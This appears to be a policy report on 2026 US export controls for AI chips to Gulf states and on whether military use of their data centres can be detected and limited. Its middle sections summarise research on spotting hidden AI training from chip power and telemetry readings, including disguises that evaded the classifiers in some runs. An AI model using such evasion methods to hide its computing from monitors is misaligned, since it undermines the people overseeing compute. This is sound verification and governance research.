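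A seller starts by finding the product on the Commerce Control List. Entry 3A090.a covers the most powerful AI chips, generally those with a total processing performance of 4,800 or more. A GB300 scores about 60,000. Entry 3A090.b covers somewhat weaker chips, and 4A090 covers computers that contain either kind. The list gives regional stability as the reason for controlling AI chips.

The seller then checks the destination. BIS puts close partners in Country Group A and countries that raise particular concerns in Group D, which has subgroups for national security (D:1), chemical and biological weapons (D:3), missile technology (D:4) and American arms embargoes (D:5). If the product needs a licence for that destination, the seller may still be able to use a licence exception, a standing permission for shipments that meet published conditions. The broadest relevant exception is Strategic Trade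 Authorization (STA), which is mainly for countries in subgroup A:5.

Part 744 of the EAR can require a licence for a product that would otherwise need none, depending on what the seller knows about the buyer and its plans. Its rules cover weapons of mass destruction, some missile projects, blacklisted companies and the armed forces of certain countries.

### The military end-use rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's general rule on military customers is *§ 744.21 Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'*. It defines a military end use as building a product into a military item, or using it to support the operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul, refurbishment, development or production of military items. These are the items on the US Munitions List and the less sensitive military equipment on the Commerce Control List.

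Software that guides a missile or schedules a fighter jet's repairs therefore counts as a military end use, but a language model that writes an army's recruiting advertisements doesn't, because it supports no military item. The rule would usually still cover the advertisements because it also applies to military end users, which include the armed services, the national police, most government intelligence bodies and anyone whose work is meant to support a military end use.

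But the rule applies only to certain countries, which in the version that the Bureau of Industry and Security last updated in December 2024 were Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Nicaragua, Russia and Venezuela. No Gulf state with an American chip deal is on that list. The companion rule on military intelligence, *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)*, covers most of the same countries and those under the strictest American embargoes, including Iran. Neither rule would require Nvidia to get a licence even if it knew that the Emirati air force would use its chips to choose bombing targets.

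### The UAE rule, clause by clause

Before 10 July 2026 the UAE belonged to Country Group B, which allows some licence exceptions, and to D:3 and D:4, which block many of them. The UAE rule removed it from both D subgroups and added it to A:5. *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026), an alert from the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, points out that A:5 is an odd fit. The UAE belongs to none of the four international groups that coordinate controls on arms, missile technology, chemical and biological goods, and nuclear supplies. BIS therefore limited the main benefits to recipients on a new list, Supplement No. 8.

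| Recipient in the UAE | AI chips without a licence | STA | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the defence ministry and armed forces | Yes | Yes | None |
| G42 and Core42 | Yes | No | 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None |
| MGX | No, but BIS intends to review applications favourably | No | None |
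| EDGE and other state-owned companies not on the list | No | No | None |

The UAE's removal from D:4 in July lifted two restrictions on weapons work, according to the Federal Register text. Sellers had needed a licence for any item under the EAR if they knew that someone in the UAE would use it for a rocket or drone with a range of at least 300 kilometres or an unclear range. Americans had also needed permission to support such projects. Missile parts on the Commerce Control List still need authorisation, and BIS still bans unlicensed exports for missiles or drones of any range that would carry nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. An American engineer may also still need State Department approval under ITAR to help an Emirati company develop a weapon.

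The change also affects hacking tools. The Authorized Cybersecurity Exports licence exception covers tools such as intrusion software and network surveillance equipment, but generally excludes government users in Group D countries. Emirati government bodies now appear to be eligible, according to the law firms Squire Patton Boggs and Covington. Squire Patton Boggs noted that BIS did not draw attention to this. Sellers still cannot use the exception if they have reason to know that the buyer will use the tools to break into systems without the owner's permission. That limit will be hard to enforce in a country whose government has reportedly had people's phones hacked before.

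Emirati government agencies get full use of STA, which covers goods controlled for national security, regional stability and several other reasons, but not goods controlled for missile technology reasons. Sellers using STA must notify the recipient, obtain assurances and keep records. AI chips for these agencies need neither a licence nor an exception, so STA's conditions don't appear to apply to those chips.

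The government's approval doesn't cover state-owned corporations, or the contractors and grantees of government agencies. It therefore excludes EDGE, even though EDGE works for the armed forces. It is less clear whether the approval covers the Technology Innovation Institute, because the rule doesn't define a government agency. The institute is a state research centre, but it also develops defence software and has an agreement with EDGE.

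G42 and Core42 can receive AI chips without a licence for 270 days. According to the rule's preamble, they should apply for further approval if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027, but the preamble does not define that phrase. According to Just Security, Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors would own most of G42. The regulation itself doesn't mention the companies' nationality. It ends both approvals on 6 April unless BIS issues a notice, so G42 might still need that notice even if it becomes a U.S. company.

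Becoming a US company could also complicate G42's military work, because a company organised under US law is a "US person" and may need State Department approval to help a foreign force use or develop weapons. G42 could avoid some of these approval requirements by placing a US holding company above an Emirati operating company, depending on what BIS accepts as a US company.

The entry for American companies covers their subsidiaries, while the entry for G42 lists only one unit, G42 Cloud Technology. G42's satellite company Space42, its data-centre builder Khazna and the chip buyer Aleria are not listed by name. Nothing had been added to the list by 26 August, according to CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 740*.

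Any company in the UAE can apply to BIS to join the list. The Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The rule gives no role to the Defense Department, which normally helps review export licences. BIS says it will consider American security interests and the applicant's compliance record.

### What press accounts overstated

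Early reports often made the rule sound broader than it is. Freifeld (2026) correctly reported for Reuters, in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, that the government and approved companies no longer needed licences for AI chips. But Ata's headline said that the US "grants access to advanced technologies", and Just Security wrote that Commerce had "lifted restrictions" on chip exports to the UAE. Chip exports to any Emirati recipient not on the list still require a licence, even though the UAE has joined A:5.

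The "military items" in these reports are mainly parts and less sensitive equipment under the EAR. Under the rule, the UAE still needs State Department approval for F-35s or Patriot interceptors, and MGX still needs a licence for each transaction unless another authorisation applies. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), another law firm's alert, adds that BIS's promise of favourable treatment for MGX appears in the preamble but not in the regulation.

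Just Security said the rule removed limits on Chinese companies' remote use of Emirati data centres, because those limits came from individual licences. That was a serious gap in July, although Part 744 still applied to listed recipients. The remote-access rule of November 2026 has since restricted large Chinese customers.

BIS expects the UAE rule to reduce licence applications by about 50 a year and save $950 in paperwork. Those figures understate the change, because a single licence can cover tens of thousands of chips, as G42's did in November 2025.

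### Why BIS changed the rules

BIS based its case largely on defence cooperation. The United States named the UAE a Major Defense Partner in September 2024, a status that only India then shared, and the two countries agreed to make it easier for their forces to work together. BIS also credited the UAE with a "key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. It expects STA to better equip the Emirati armed forces to serve American interests in the region. Military use of American technology is therefore a declared aim of the rule, although BIS says this about STA goods, not AI chips.

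The economic case rests on trade and on Emirati investment in the United States, which BIS values at more than $1 trillion. BIS praised the UAE's export controls and noted that BIS keeps an Export Control Officer in the country to help prevent diversion. These safeguards offer more assurance about physical shipments than about how computing is used inside a data centre.

Just Security's analysts saw no new Emirati security commitments and no visible concessions on China or Russia in return, and they argued that the United States had given up valuable control over computing. A licence lets BIS set conditions before chips are exported. Once a ministry no longer needs one, BIS has to rely on the rules that still apply or threaten to require a licence again. BIS issued the UAE rule without public comment and could reverse it quickly in the same way, but this would not bring back chips already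 in Abu Dhabi.

The other main criticism concerns money. Before the November 2025 chip approvals, Sheikh Tahnoon, who chairs G42, bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency company founded by the families of President Trump and his envoy Steve Witkoff, according to Just Security. The company, World Liberty Financial, issues USD1, a digital token meant to stay worth one dollar. MGX, which Tahnoon also chairs, used USD1 to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, according to the CNBC report *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). An issuer of such tokens usually invests the dollars it receives and keeps the interest. At an assumed 4 per cent, $2 billion would earn $80 million a year while the tokens stayed in circulation.

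Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, condemned the UAE rule and called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about it. The payments create an obvious conflict of interest, but they don't prove that Trump traded chips for them. The UAE's support during the war could also explain the rule as a whole. It explains less well why MGX, an investment company, received a promise of favourable treatment, and BIS gave no separate reason for including it.

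### Saudi Arabia and Qatar

Saudi Arabia and Qatar remain in D:3 and D:4 and have no equivalent of Supplement No. 8. The November 2026 rule restored the formal licence requirement for AI chips going to D:4 countries, according to Morrison Foerster. Its exemption for American-headquartered companies covers only five other countries. Amazon therefore appears to need a licence to bring GB300s to Riyadh but not to Abu Dhabi. Qatar's agreement with Washington promises licences but doesn't remove the need for them.

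The old missile restrictions also still apply to both countries. An American company needs permission to support a Saudi project involving missiles or drones with a range of at least 300 kilometres. Such support could include supplying computing, even if the company exports no chips for the project, because the restriction covers services.

Saudi Arabia may eventually get a similar rule. Morgan Lewis expects the UAE rule to be the template for other Gulf partners, but Squire Patton Boggs found no indication in it that BIS plans to use the model elsewhere. If the rule were extended to Saudi Arabia unchanged, the Saudi armed forces would be eligible for the chips under it, but SAMI, the state arms company, would not.

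### Does a cloud customer count as an end user?

The licence exemption for AI chips applies only if the ultimate consignee "and all end users" are on the list. Under the EAR definition that the UAE rule refers to, an end user is the person abroad who receives and ultimately uses the exported item. A cloud customer sends data to a chip and gets back results without receiving the chip, so on an ordinary reading the end user is the cloud company.

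BIS has long held that renting out computing power falls outside the EAR, which supports this reading. The opposite reading would also defeat much of the UAE rule's purpose, because Microsoft would need a licence before Emirati banks or hospitals, which aren't on the list, could use its newly imported chips.

The November rule makes the answer less certain. Under it, BIS treats large-scale remote use by Chinese companies as an end use that can require a licence. The need for a special rule suggests that ordinary rental did not need a licence before. However, Morrison Foerster says BIS also made "contestable assertions" about the legality of earlier data centres that served Chinese customers remotely, so BIS may read its older rules more broadly than the industry does.

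The form of the rental could also matter. A customer that shares chips with hundreds of others is plainly using a service, but one that leases whole racks for years, controls the room and installs its own staff is close to having received the hardware. The EAR do not clearly distinguish between the two arrangements.

It is also unclear who in the UAE needs a licence for GB300s. Covington noticed that the UAE rule rewrote the licence requirement for the weaker 3A090.b chips, naming the UAE and exempting listed recipients. For the stronger 3A090.a chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relied on an older worldwide requirement left over from the diffusion rule, and explained the exemption mainly in the preamble. In November BIS rescinded that worldwide requirement. It described its new licence requirements as additions to "the current license requirements", which suggests that it meant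 to keep the requirement for the UAE. The following cases assume that it did.

### Five cases

Suppose the UAE defence ministry wants the 700 GB300s that would run the staff system described earlier. Nvidia can sell them without a licence, even if the ministry says it will use them to search drone video and propose targets. A dealer that isn't on the list can handle the purchase, because only the ultimate consignee and end users have to be on it. The ministry can't use the chips to develop nuclear weapons, and it needs a licence to transfer them to EDGE. If EDGE's engineers ran the system for the ministry, the exclusion of contractors might apply. It would be safer for the ministry to keep possession of the chips and direct the engineers' work.

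EDGE could not buy the same 700 chips without a licence, because it is a state-owned corporation and isn't on the list. BIS could refuse the sale or approve it, and could forbid certain weapons work as a condition of approval. EDGE could also apply to join the list. The restriction affects its data centres much more than its drones, because Nvidia's small Orin modules fall below the performance thresholds for controlled AI chips. Before July, EDGE's suppliers would have needed a licence for even these modules if they knew EDGE would put them in a drone with a range of at least 300 kilometres.

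G42 can rent its licence-free chips to the defence ministry whether or not a cloud customer counts as an end user, because G42 and the ministry are both on the list. G42's approval expires in April, after which it would need a licence to import more chips, but it wouldn't have to return the ones it has or stop serving existing customers because of the expiry. The chips G42 bought under its November 2025 licence came with unpublished security and reporting conditions, which may have forbidden military use. But the EAR generally release a buyer from such conditions once it could receive the same goods without a licence. The conditions therefore seem to have lapsed in July, unless G42 also accepted them in a separate agreement. It is unclear whether they would apply again if G42's approval expired.

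If EDGE rents the chips from G42 instead, whether G42 needs a licence depends on how BIS treats cloud customers. On the ordinary reading of the rules, G42 remains the only end user and doesn't need one. EDGE could then train a targeting model on chips it would need a licence to buy. If BIS decided that EDGE was an end user, the rental would be an in-country transfer to an unlisted company, and G42 would need a licence. An exclusive lease of whole racks would carry the greatest legal risk. Nvidia would also be at risk if it knew at the time of sale that G42 was buying the chips for EDGE.

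This case makes the exclusion of state-owned companies look weak. BIS kept EDGE off the list, but EDGE could avoid most of the restriction by renting chips, as long as BIS keeps to its traditional view of cloud computing. An American cloud company could probably rent chips to EDGE too, because the EAR no longer restrict American support for Emirati missile projects. The company would still have to consider ITAR if its staff helped develop a weapon, and its own terms of service might forbid the work.

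Humain's position is different because it holds its chips under a licence. No general American rule bars it from renting them to the Saudi defence ministry, since the military end-use rule doesn't cover Saudi Arabia and a cloud customer probably isn't an end user. But a licence authorises only the transaction described in the application, subject to any conditions BIS adds. Renting chips to the ministry could therefore break the licence if Humain promised to serve only civilian customers, but could be lawful if it disclosed plans for government customers and BIS accepted them.

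Missile work would carry more risk than other military work, even if Humain's licence allowed military customers. Switching chips from civilian work to designing a missile with a range of 300 kilometres could count as a change of end use, and so as an in-country transfer that needs its own licence. Whether the chips can be used for logistics or drone surveillance depends on the unpublished conditions of Humain's licence.

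## Can anyone tell when a civilian data centre does military work?

Suppose Humain's licence forbids military work, but one night 700 of its GB300s search drone video for the Saudi air force. The chips stay in the approved building, Humain still owns them, and no goods cross a border. By morning, the chips could be processing bank customers' questions again.

An outsider trying to detect military work in a civilian data centre would have to know where the chips are, who is using them and what they are computing. The available checks locate chips well and identify customers fairly well, but they reveal little about what the work is for. In the UAE, the armed forces may lawfully use the chips, so a check that found military work there could inform Washington without exposing a violation. Detection matters more where a licence or a company's terms forbid such work.

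### Where is the chip?

BIS posts Export Control Officers to embassies and consulates, where they visit buyers to confirm that goods are at the location listed in the paperwork. According to BIS's *Annual Report to Congress*, the agency completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, all but 54 of them after shipment. These checks covered every kind of product that BIS controls. The agency also processed about 30,500 licence applications in calendar 2025. At that rate, officers could check only about one application in 17, even if they checked nothing else.

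Inspectors could still learn a good deal about missing chips from a few visits. If someone had removed 700 of 35,000 chips, an inspector who checked for 150 randomly chosen serial numbers would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. The inspector would learn much less about how the remaining chips are used, because a rack that serves a hospital looks the same as one that serves an air force.

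Staffing affects how often officials inspect data centres. In a review of firearms exports, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, warned that BIS risked inconsistent monitoring without dedicated staff for its checks. The problem should be smaller in the UAE, where BIS has an Export Control Officer, and BIS reports a large increase in enforcement staff in 2026.

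Location verification could cover the time between visits. Each advanced chip holds a secret cryptographic key that proves its identity. A trusted server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a message, which the chip signs with this key and returns. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes three milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away, roughly the distance from Abu Dhabi to Doha. An operator can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer because they can't make the signal travel faster.

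*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains that several landmarks together can narrow the area where a chip could be. Manufacturers could add this function through a firmware update, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), and a proposed US law, the Chip Security Act, would require some form of location verification. The method can also disprove a cloud company's claim about where a chip is. In a test for *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026), only one of the 169 measuring points that responded gave a physically impossible result, because its operator had registered the wrong location.

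*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) says that timing checks can usually locate a chip only to the level of a country. If Humain moved 700 chips to an air base 50 kilometres away, the extra half a millisecond in response time could go unnoticed among ordinary network delays. The check also depends on keeping each chip's key secret. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that anyone who extracted a key could make another chip answer in the original's place. Even if the result is reliable, someone must act on it. *5G CATS* (2026), which proposes a chip that enforces its own location limits, notes that timing checks and Nvidia's opt-in monitoring service only report whether a chip is inside the approved region.

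### Who is using it?

Cloud operators can check customers much as banks do, by asking for registration papers and the names of owners, comparing the names with sanctions lists and looking at where payments come from. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets out such requirements for sales of less advanced chips to China. An applicant must describe the buyer's identity checks and site security, and list remote users that are based in, or have parent companies in, eight places, including China, Iran and Russia. The policy does not cover sales to Gulf buyers, whose licences may contain similar conditions that BIS has not published.

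Identity checks can expose a Chinese company behind a Dubai shell firm, but a Gulf defence ministry can open an account in its own name. Humain would know who the customer was but would have little reason to tell Washington about work for the government that owns it. An American operator would have more reason to report such work, but it might know only the name of a reseller, such as Core42's partner Solutions+, which supplies computing to many government bodies.

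Operators also keep usage records, at least for billing. These typically show how many chips each account used and for how long, and how much data it stored and moved. Such records helped Microsoft confirm part of the press reports about Israel's use of its cloud. They can also reveal a change that a customer would struggle to explain, such as a tax office suddenly running 700 chips all night.

Network records are another clue. The 1,000 drone feeds in the earlier estimate would bring in 5 gigabits a second around the clock, with very little going out. But a city's traffic cameras would produce much the same pattern, so an investigator would need to know where the video came from. Exporters must keep their own records for five years, as the Federal Register text of the UAE rule mentions, but these records describe shipments rather than computing jobs. Humain writes the usage logs at any site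 it runs and could alter them.

### Can power readings reveal the type of work?

Training and inference make a chip behave differently. In inference, data only passes forward through the model. Training adds a backward pass, which takes about twice as much computing as the forward pass, and then an update of the weights. Repeating these steps produces a regular pattern in the chip's power use and memory traffic. A classifier, a program that sorts recordings into types, can learn to recognise this pattern without access to the model or its data.

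Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used a classifier to detect machine-learning training from nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU. Over five rounds, they disguised training as other work, then taught the classifier to recognise the disguises. It distinguished training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of the other work. Detection fell to between 43 and 87 per cent for unfamiliar disguises designed with knowledge of the classifier. Disguised training was easier to detect when it ran on several chips, with detection rates of at least 99.6 per cent, partly because the chips exchange data in recognisable patterns.

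At that false-alarm rate, a site with 35,000 chips that ran only inference would have about 1,070 chips wrongly flagged at any moment. The readings also pass through software that the operator controls. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that a real system would need tamper-proof hardware to stop an operator from falsifying them.

Without relying on the operator's software, an inspector could identify the type of work a chip is doing by clamping a sensor around its power cables. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, tried this on one Nvidia H200, taking 10 million readings a second for five seconds at a time. The 930 ordinary recordings covered 17 open models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy on models that were not in its training data.

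They then made 680 recordings of training disguised in four ways. The classifier detected at least 99 per cent of the recordings for three of the disguises, even when it had no earlier examples of that disguise. It detected only 48 to 88 per cent for the fourth, but an extra rule raised this to at least 98 per cent. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent. An inspector would still need access to the hardware and probably a permanent presence at the site.

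*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reversed the method. The operator declares what it will run, the inspector records that work, and a monitor later flags anything that looks different. The test used 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200 running a small language model. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but at that rate 35,000 chips would produce about 4,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would have to combine readings or monitor only a sample of the chips.

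This method depends on a good reference recording. When Kimpson left idle time out of the reference, the monitor sounded the alarm during 99.97 per cent of idle time, an obvious failure. A corrupted recording is more dangerous because it can make the monitor miss hidden training without warning. Inspectors can catch some of these failures by running known training and checking that the alarm sounds.

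A meter on the whole building would be less intrusive than thousands of sensors. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) searches simulated power data for the cycle of a large training run, which repeats about once a second. The method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training in five-minute observations, with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. The best disguise hid training in up to 73 per cent of these observations, but a full day's monitoring still caught at least 87 per cent of the runs. In small-scale tests, that disguise required 93 to 267 per cent more computing to reach the same result. Other work with a similar cycle can cause false alarms.

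Power readings are much worse at measuring how much undeclared work took place. A meter records total energy, but the energy per operation varies with the data, the number format and the chip's settings. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), by the same three researchers, uses measurements from A100 chips to calculate how much extra work could escape notice. An operator could hide work using at least 41 per cent of the machine's capacity. An inspector with much more access, including the ability to rerun the declared work, could reduce this to 5.9 per cent. Across 35,000 chips, an operator could still hide the work of about 2,065, almost three times the size of the 700-chip staff system.

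None of these experiments tried to separate civilian from military work. Such an attempt would probably fail, because the chips do the same arithmetic for both. Kimpson's monitor could perhaps detect a new job at a data centre that ran only one hospital's model, but a new job would not stand out on a public cloud, where customers run new software every day. In the Gulf, classification would be most useful for finding a large training run, which could occupy the whole site for months. The staff system would be harder to identify because it runs inference, as banks and chatbots also do.

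### Can an operator read the work itself?

The content of a computing job is the most direct evidence of its purpose. An operator can store prompts and answers, use another model to flag suspicious ones and have staff read those. A request to rank aircraft for a strike on a radar station would stand out, but a request from the same headquarters to shorten a report or schedule fuel trucks might not. Image analysis often involves no written prompt, so a reviewer would have to watch the video to see what the software was looking for.

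Software would have to read most of the language model's answers. If the 5,000 officers in the earlier estimate used their model at full capacity all day, it would write about 16 billion words, or 72 million answers at an assumed 300 tokens each. If the software wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000, staff would have 7,200 false alarms to check each day.

Review also requires an operator that can see the prompts. A customer that rents bare chips can install an open model and keep its prompts and answers private. The cloud company might then know only that the customer was renting 700 chips.

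### What happened with American weapons?

The United States has monitored exported weapons for much longer than AI chips, and its record suggests that even physical objects are hard to track once an ally owns them. The State Department's Blue Lantern programme checks weapons and parts that companies sell abroad under the department's licences. Officials verify that the buyer exists and the order is genuine, and after delivery they check that the goods are where they should be.

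The department started more than 390 checks in 82 countries in fiscal 2025, but only about 20, or 5 per cent, were in the Middle East and North Africa, according to *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*, a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. In that region, 33 per cent of the cases closed that year had unfavourable results, down from 55.3 per cent a year earlier. Worldwide, the most common cause of an unfavourable result was a refusal to cooperate, so such a result does not prove diversion.

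The Pentagon's Golden Sentry programme monitors weapons supplied through government channels. American officials in the recipient country make at least one routine check each quarter. For the most sensitive weapons, they also inspect storage sites and compare serial numbers every year. One official told auditors that he always looked at the seals on missile containers and examined the missile if a seal was broken. AI chips have no comparable seal to show an inspector that a customer has loaded targeting software.

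Even these inventories depend on staff and access. Defense News' *Over $13 billion in US military aid to Israel improperly tracked* (2025) reported that the Pentagon had records for 44 per cent of the most closely monitored equipment in Israel in November 2024, down from 69 per cent before the Gaza war. In Ukraine, by contrast, the Pentagon's inspector general (DoD OIG) found that inventory compliance rose from 40 to 88 per cent in about a year, while the amount of equipment grew.

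Golden Sentry, the Pentagon's programme for monitoring exported arms, is weakest at checking what buyers use them for. GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025) repeats an earlier finding that the Pentagon had not designed its monitoring to detect unauthorised uses. By February 2025 the Pentagon was tracking 158 possible violations of all kinds worldwide, 12 of which American officials had learned of from news or social media. The State Department had reported only three violations to Congress since 2019, and it could not show that it had assessed most of the others against the legal test for reporting. GAO examined 12 incidents in detail and found that the government had approved at least $46 billion in new arms sales to the countries involved while investigations were under way.

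The record of monitoring in the Gulf is no better. GAO's *Persian Gulf* (2011) criticised gaps across six states. GAO's *Yemen* (2022) examined at least $54.6 billion in American military support to Saudi Arabia and the UAE from fiscal 2015 to 2021. Despite several reports that Saudi and Emirati attacks had caused extensive civilian harm in Yemen, the Pentagon had not reported any possible unauthorised use of American equipment, and the State Department could not provide evidence that it had investigated any.

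By spring 2026, GAO had closed one of its four recommendations. The State Department issued guidance in August 2023 on how to respond to reports that American weapons had harmed civilians. As of February 2026, the Pentagon had not finished its own guidance on reporting misuse. It said its training had helped reduce civilian harm, but it had not made the full assessment GAO wanted, and in March it cited changed priorities. The State Department had briefed Congress on Yemen but had not covered the points GAO said the law required.

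### Why is the purpose so hard to check?

| Check | Where is the chip? | Who is using it? | What is it computing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site inspection | Yes, on the day of the visit | Partly, from the owner and staff | No |
| Location verification | Yes, usually to the country | No | No |
| Customer identity checks | No | Yes, unless a reseller hides the user | Only what the customer declares |
| Usage records | Partly, if they name the site | Usually the account holder | Amount and timing, but not purpose |
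| Workload classification | No | No | Training or inference, but not purpose |
| Review of prompts and outputs | No | Sometimes, from the content | Yes, if the operator can read them |

A buyer can reveal a chip's serial number or a customer's name without giving away much, but checking what the chip is used for may mean opening patient records, bank transactions or a company's plans. Each additional person who reads this data could leak it, and privacy law or a customer's contract may forbid the review. Nvidia's recent chips also have a mode that encrypts data so that even the data centre's operator cannot read it. A hospital would want that protection, but it would also stop the operator from noticing if another customer was planning air strikes.

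Sovereignty is an even bigger obstacle when the customer is a government. An American inspector who read an Emirati military staff's prompts could learn more than one who counted missiles, including which targets the staff had chosen and which of its units were short of fuel. The UAE would probably not allow this, just as the Pentagon would probably not let Emirati officials read what its officers type into Maven. Gulf governments are also paying for "sovereign" AI partly to keep such information from foreigners. They could appoint their own reviewers, but Washington would then have to trust the government it wanted to check.

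## Which limits on military use could work between allies?

Outsiders can find out where AI chips are and often who rents them, but rarely what they are used for. Limits on military use are therefore easier to enforce if they apply to specific customers rather than specific tasks. Before choosing any limits, American officials have to decide what they want to prevent, and they disagree. Some want the UAE to become a stronger military partner, others prefer that the chips be used only for civilian work, and many care mainly about China.

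### Three aims that need different limits

BIS and US Central Command want stronger Emirati forces. BIS gave this as a reason for the UAE rule, and Central Command is planning a joint AI unit in Abu Dhabi. An official who shares this aim would let the Emirati air force use GB300s to plan air defences or propose targets. The limits would cover weapons of mass destruction and transfers to groups such as Sudan's RSF, and might require the UAE to investigate strikes that harm civilians.

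A civilian-only policy would fit the declared purpose of the 2025 deals. It would need a ban on military customers and a way to detect breaches. The members of Congress who opposed an arms sale to the UAE over Sudan would probably favour such a policy, though their objection was to weapons, not chips. Washington has already abandoned this policy for the Emirati armed forces, which can import the chips without a licence, but could still apply it to Saudi Arabia.

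Limits that keep China from getting the chips have the broadest support. IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) reported a survey for the Ronald Reagan Institute in which 64 per cent of respondents wanted chip trade policy to put preventing a Chinese military advantage in AI first. Only 24 per cent preferred letting American companies sell their technology abroad. Such limits call for checks on where the chips are and whether customers have Chinese owners. The Emirati air force would pass both checks, so they would not restrict its own use of the chips.

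The aims can conflict within a single contract. A term that made G42 turn away Emirati military customers would weaken the UAE as a partner and do nothing to prevent Chinese access. An official who wanted to strengthen the UAE and keep China out would allow the Emirati armed forces as customers and check who owns all the others. American rules have done roughly this in the UAE since November 2026.

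### Six kinds of limit

| Limit | What it forbids | Who enforces it | After a breach | What the ally loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written end-use assurance | Whatever the buyer promises not to do | BIS, if it learns of the breach | Penalties or refusal of later licences | Little, unless inspections come with it |
| Ban on named tenants or tasks | Use by listed bodies, or for listed work | The data centre's operator, then BIS | The operator closes the account; BIS can stop deliveries | Convenient computing for its forces |
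| Operation by a US company | Whatever the law and the company's terms forbid | The company | Service can end the same day | Secrecy and control |
| Staged approval with an expiry date | Imports beyond each stage or after the date | BIS | No new chips, but old ones keep running | Certainty for planners and investors |
| Consent before onward transfer | Passing on chips or, by contract, models and data | BIS for chips; for data, nobody reliably | Lost licences, if anyone finds out | Freedom to help its own partners |
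| Regional-balance review | Nothing in itself, but it can delay or stop a sale | The president and Congress | No effect on chips already delivered | Time and privacy |

A written assurance is the easiest term for an ally to accept, but its value depends on how precisely it is worded. In Yemen, American and Emirati officials could disagree about whether militias under coalition supervision counted as outsiders. An assurance that Humain will use its chips for "civilian purposes" would lead to similar disagreement about whether an air force's payroll or a coastguard's cameras qualified. The wording should make clear whether the limit depends on who the customer is or what the chips are used for.

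A ban on named tenants is much easier to enforce than a ban on a use such as "target selection". Humain can look up whether a customer is the Saudi defence ministry or the arms company SAMI, and an auditor can compare the answer with payment records. Target selection is harder to detect, because a commander can ask for a list of vehicles near a road without mentioning an attack. A ban on military tenants also stops harmless work, such as scheduling ambulances for an army hospital. Washington could exempt some services by name, but it would then have to check them.

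An American operator is the most capable enforcer in the table because it can cut off a customer without waiting for an official. But it enforces its own terms as well as the government's, and its interests may differ from those of both governments. After Washington's interruption of Anthropic's models in June, a force that has to keep operating during a war would be wise to keep an open model on its own chips, where the operator can't monitor it.

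Staged approvals give BIS a penalty that it might use. During the period that American auditors studied, the US government approved billions of dollars in new arms sales to countries under investigation for possible misuse, so a threat to cut off an ally completely is not very credible. Suppose BIS released G42's 35,000 chips in five batches of 7,000 and held each batch until an auditor had approved the previous one. A missed audit would delay the next delivery without anyone having to accuse the UAE of wrongdoing. The first batch would still be ten times what the 700-chip staff system needs, so staging protects against a large training run better than against everyday military use. BIS also regains some influence when the chips wear out or become outdated and the buyer wants replacements.

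An intelligence agency that receives a secret from a foreign partner normally asks for consent before passing it to a third country. Washington could ask for the same right over target lists the UAE makes with American chips. The UAE would have good reason to refuse, because the satellite pictures, analysts and conclusions would be Emirati. It could more easily accept a narrower clause that bars it from giving named armed groups any targeting data, whatever computer produced it. Investigators would still struggle to detect a breach, but a leak or a defector could reveal one.

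In a review of the regional balance, officials could answer the questions that presidents already answer for arms sales, including how Israel could respond. They would have to consider the buyer's data, weapons and trained people as well as the number of chips. Congress could then vote against a sale, but such votes rarely stop one. In 2019 President Trump vetoed resolutions against arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the UAE, and Congress failed to override him. A review would therefore help mainly by making the administration write down its reasoning.

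### Adapting the China rule for a Gulf licence

BIS already sets conditions on chip customers in a country it distrusts. Until January 2026, it presumed it would refuse applications to sell China chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200. It then began to consider these applications individually. The seller must show that the sale won't delay American orders, and that shipments of the product to China and Macau won't exceed half of those to American customers. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips. Besides the customer checks described earlier, the Chinese buyer must keep unauthorised users out of its cloud services, for both training and inference.

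The laboratory test is the firmest of these conditions but would be the least useful in the Gulf, because a chip's speed gives no information about its user. The customer conditions would suit the region better, but a drafter would have to change them in four ways.

- *Whom the list covers.* The China rule asks for remote users with ties to eight named places. A civilian-only Saudi licence would ask instead for any armed force, intelligence service or arms company, Saudi or foreign, including those that buy through a reseller.
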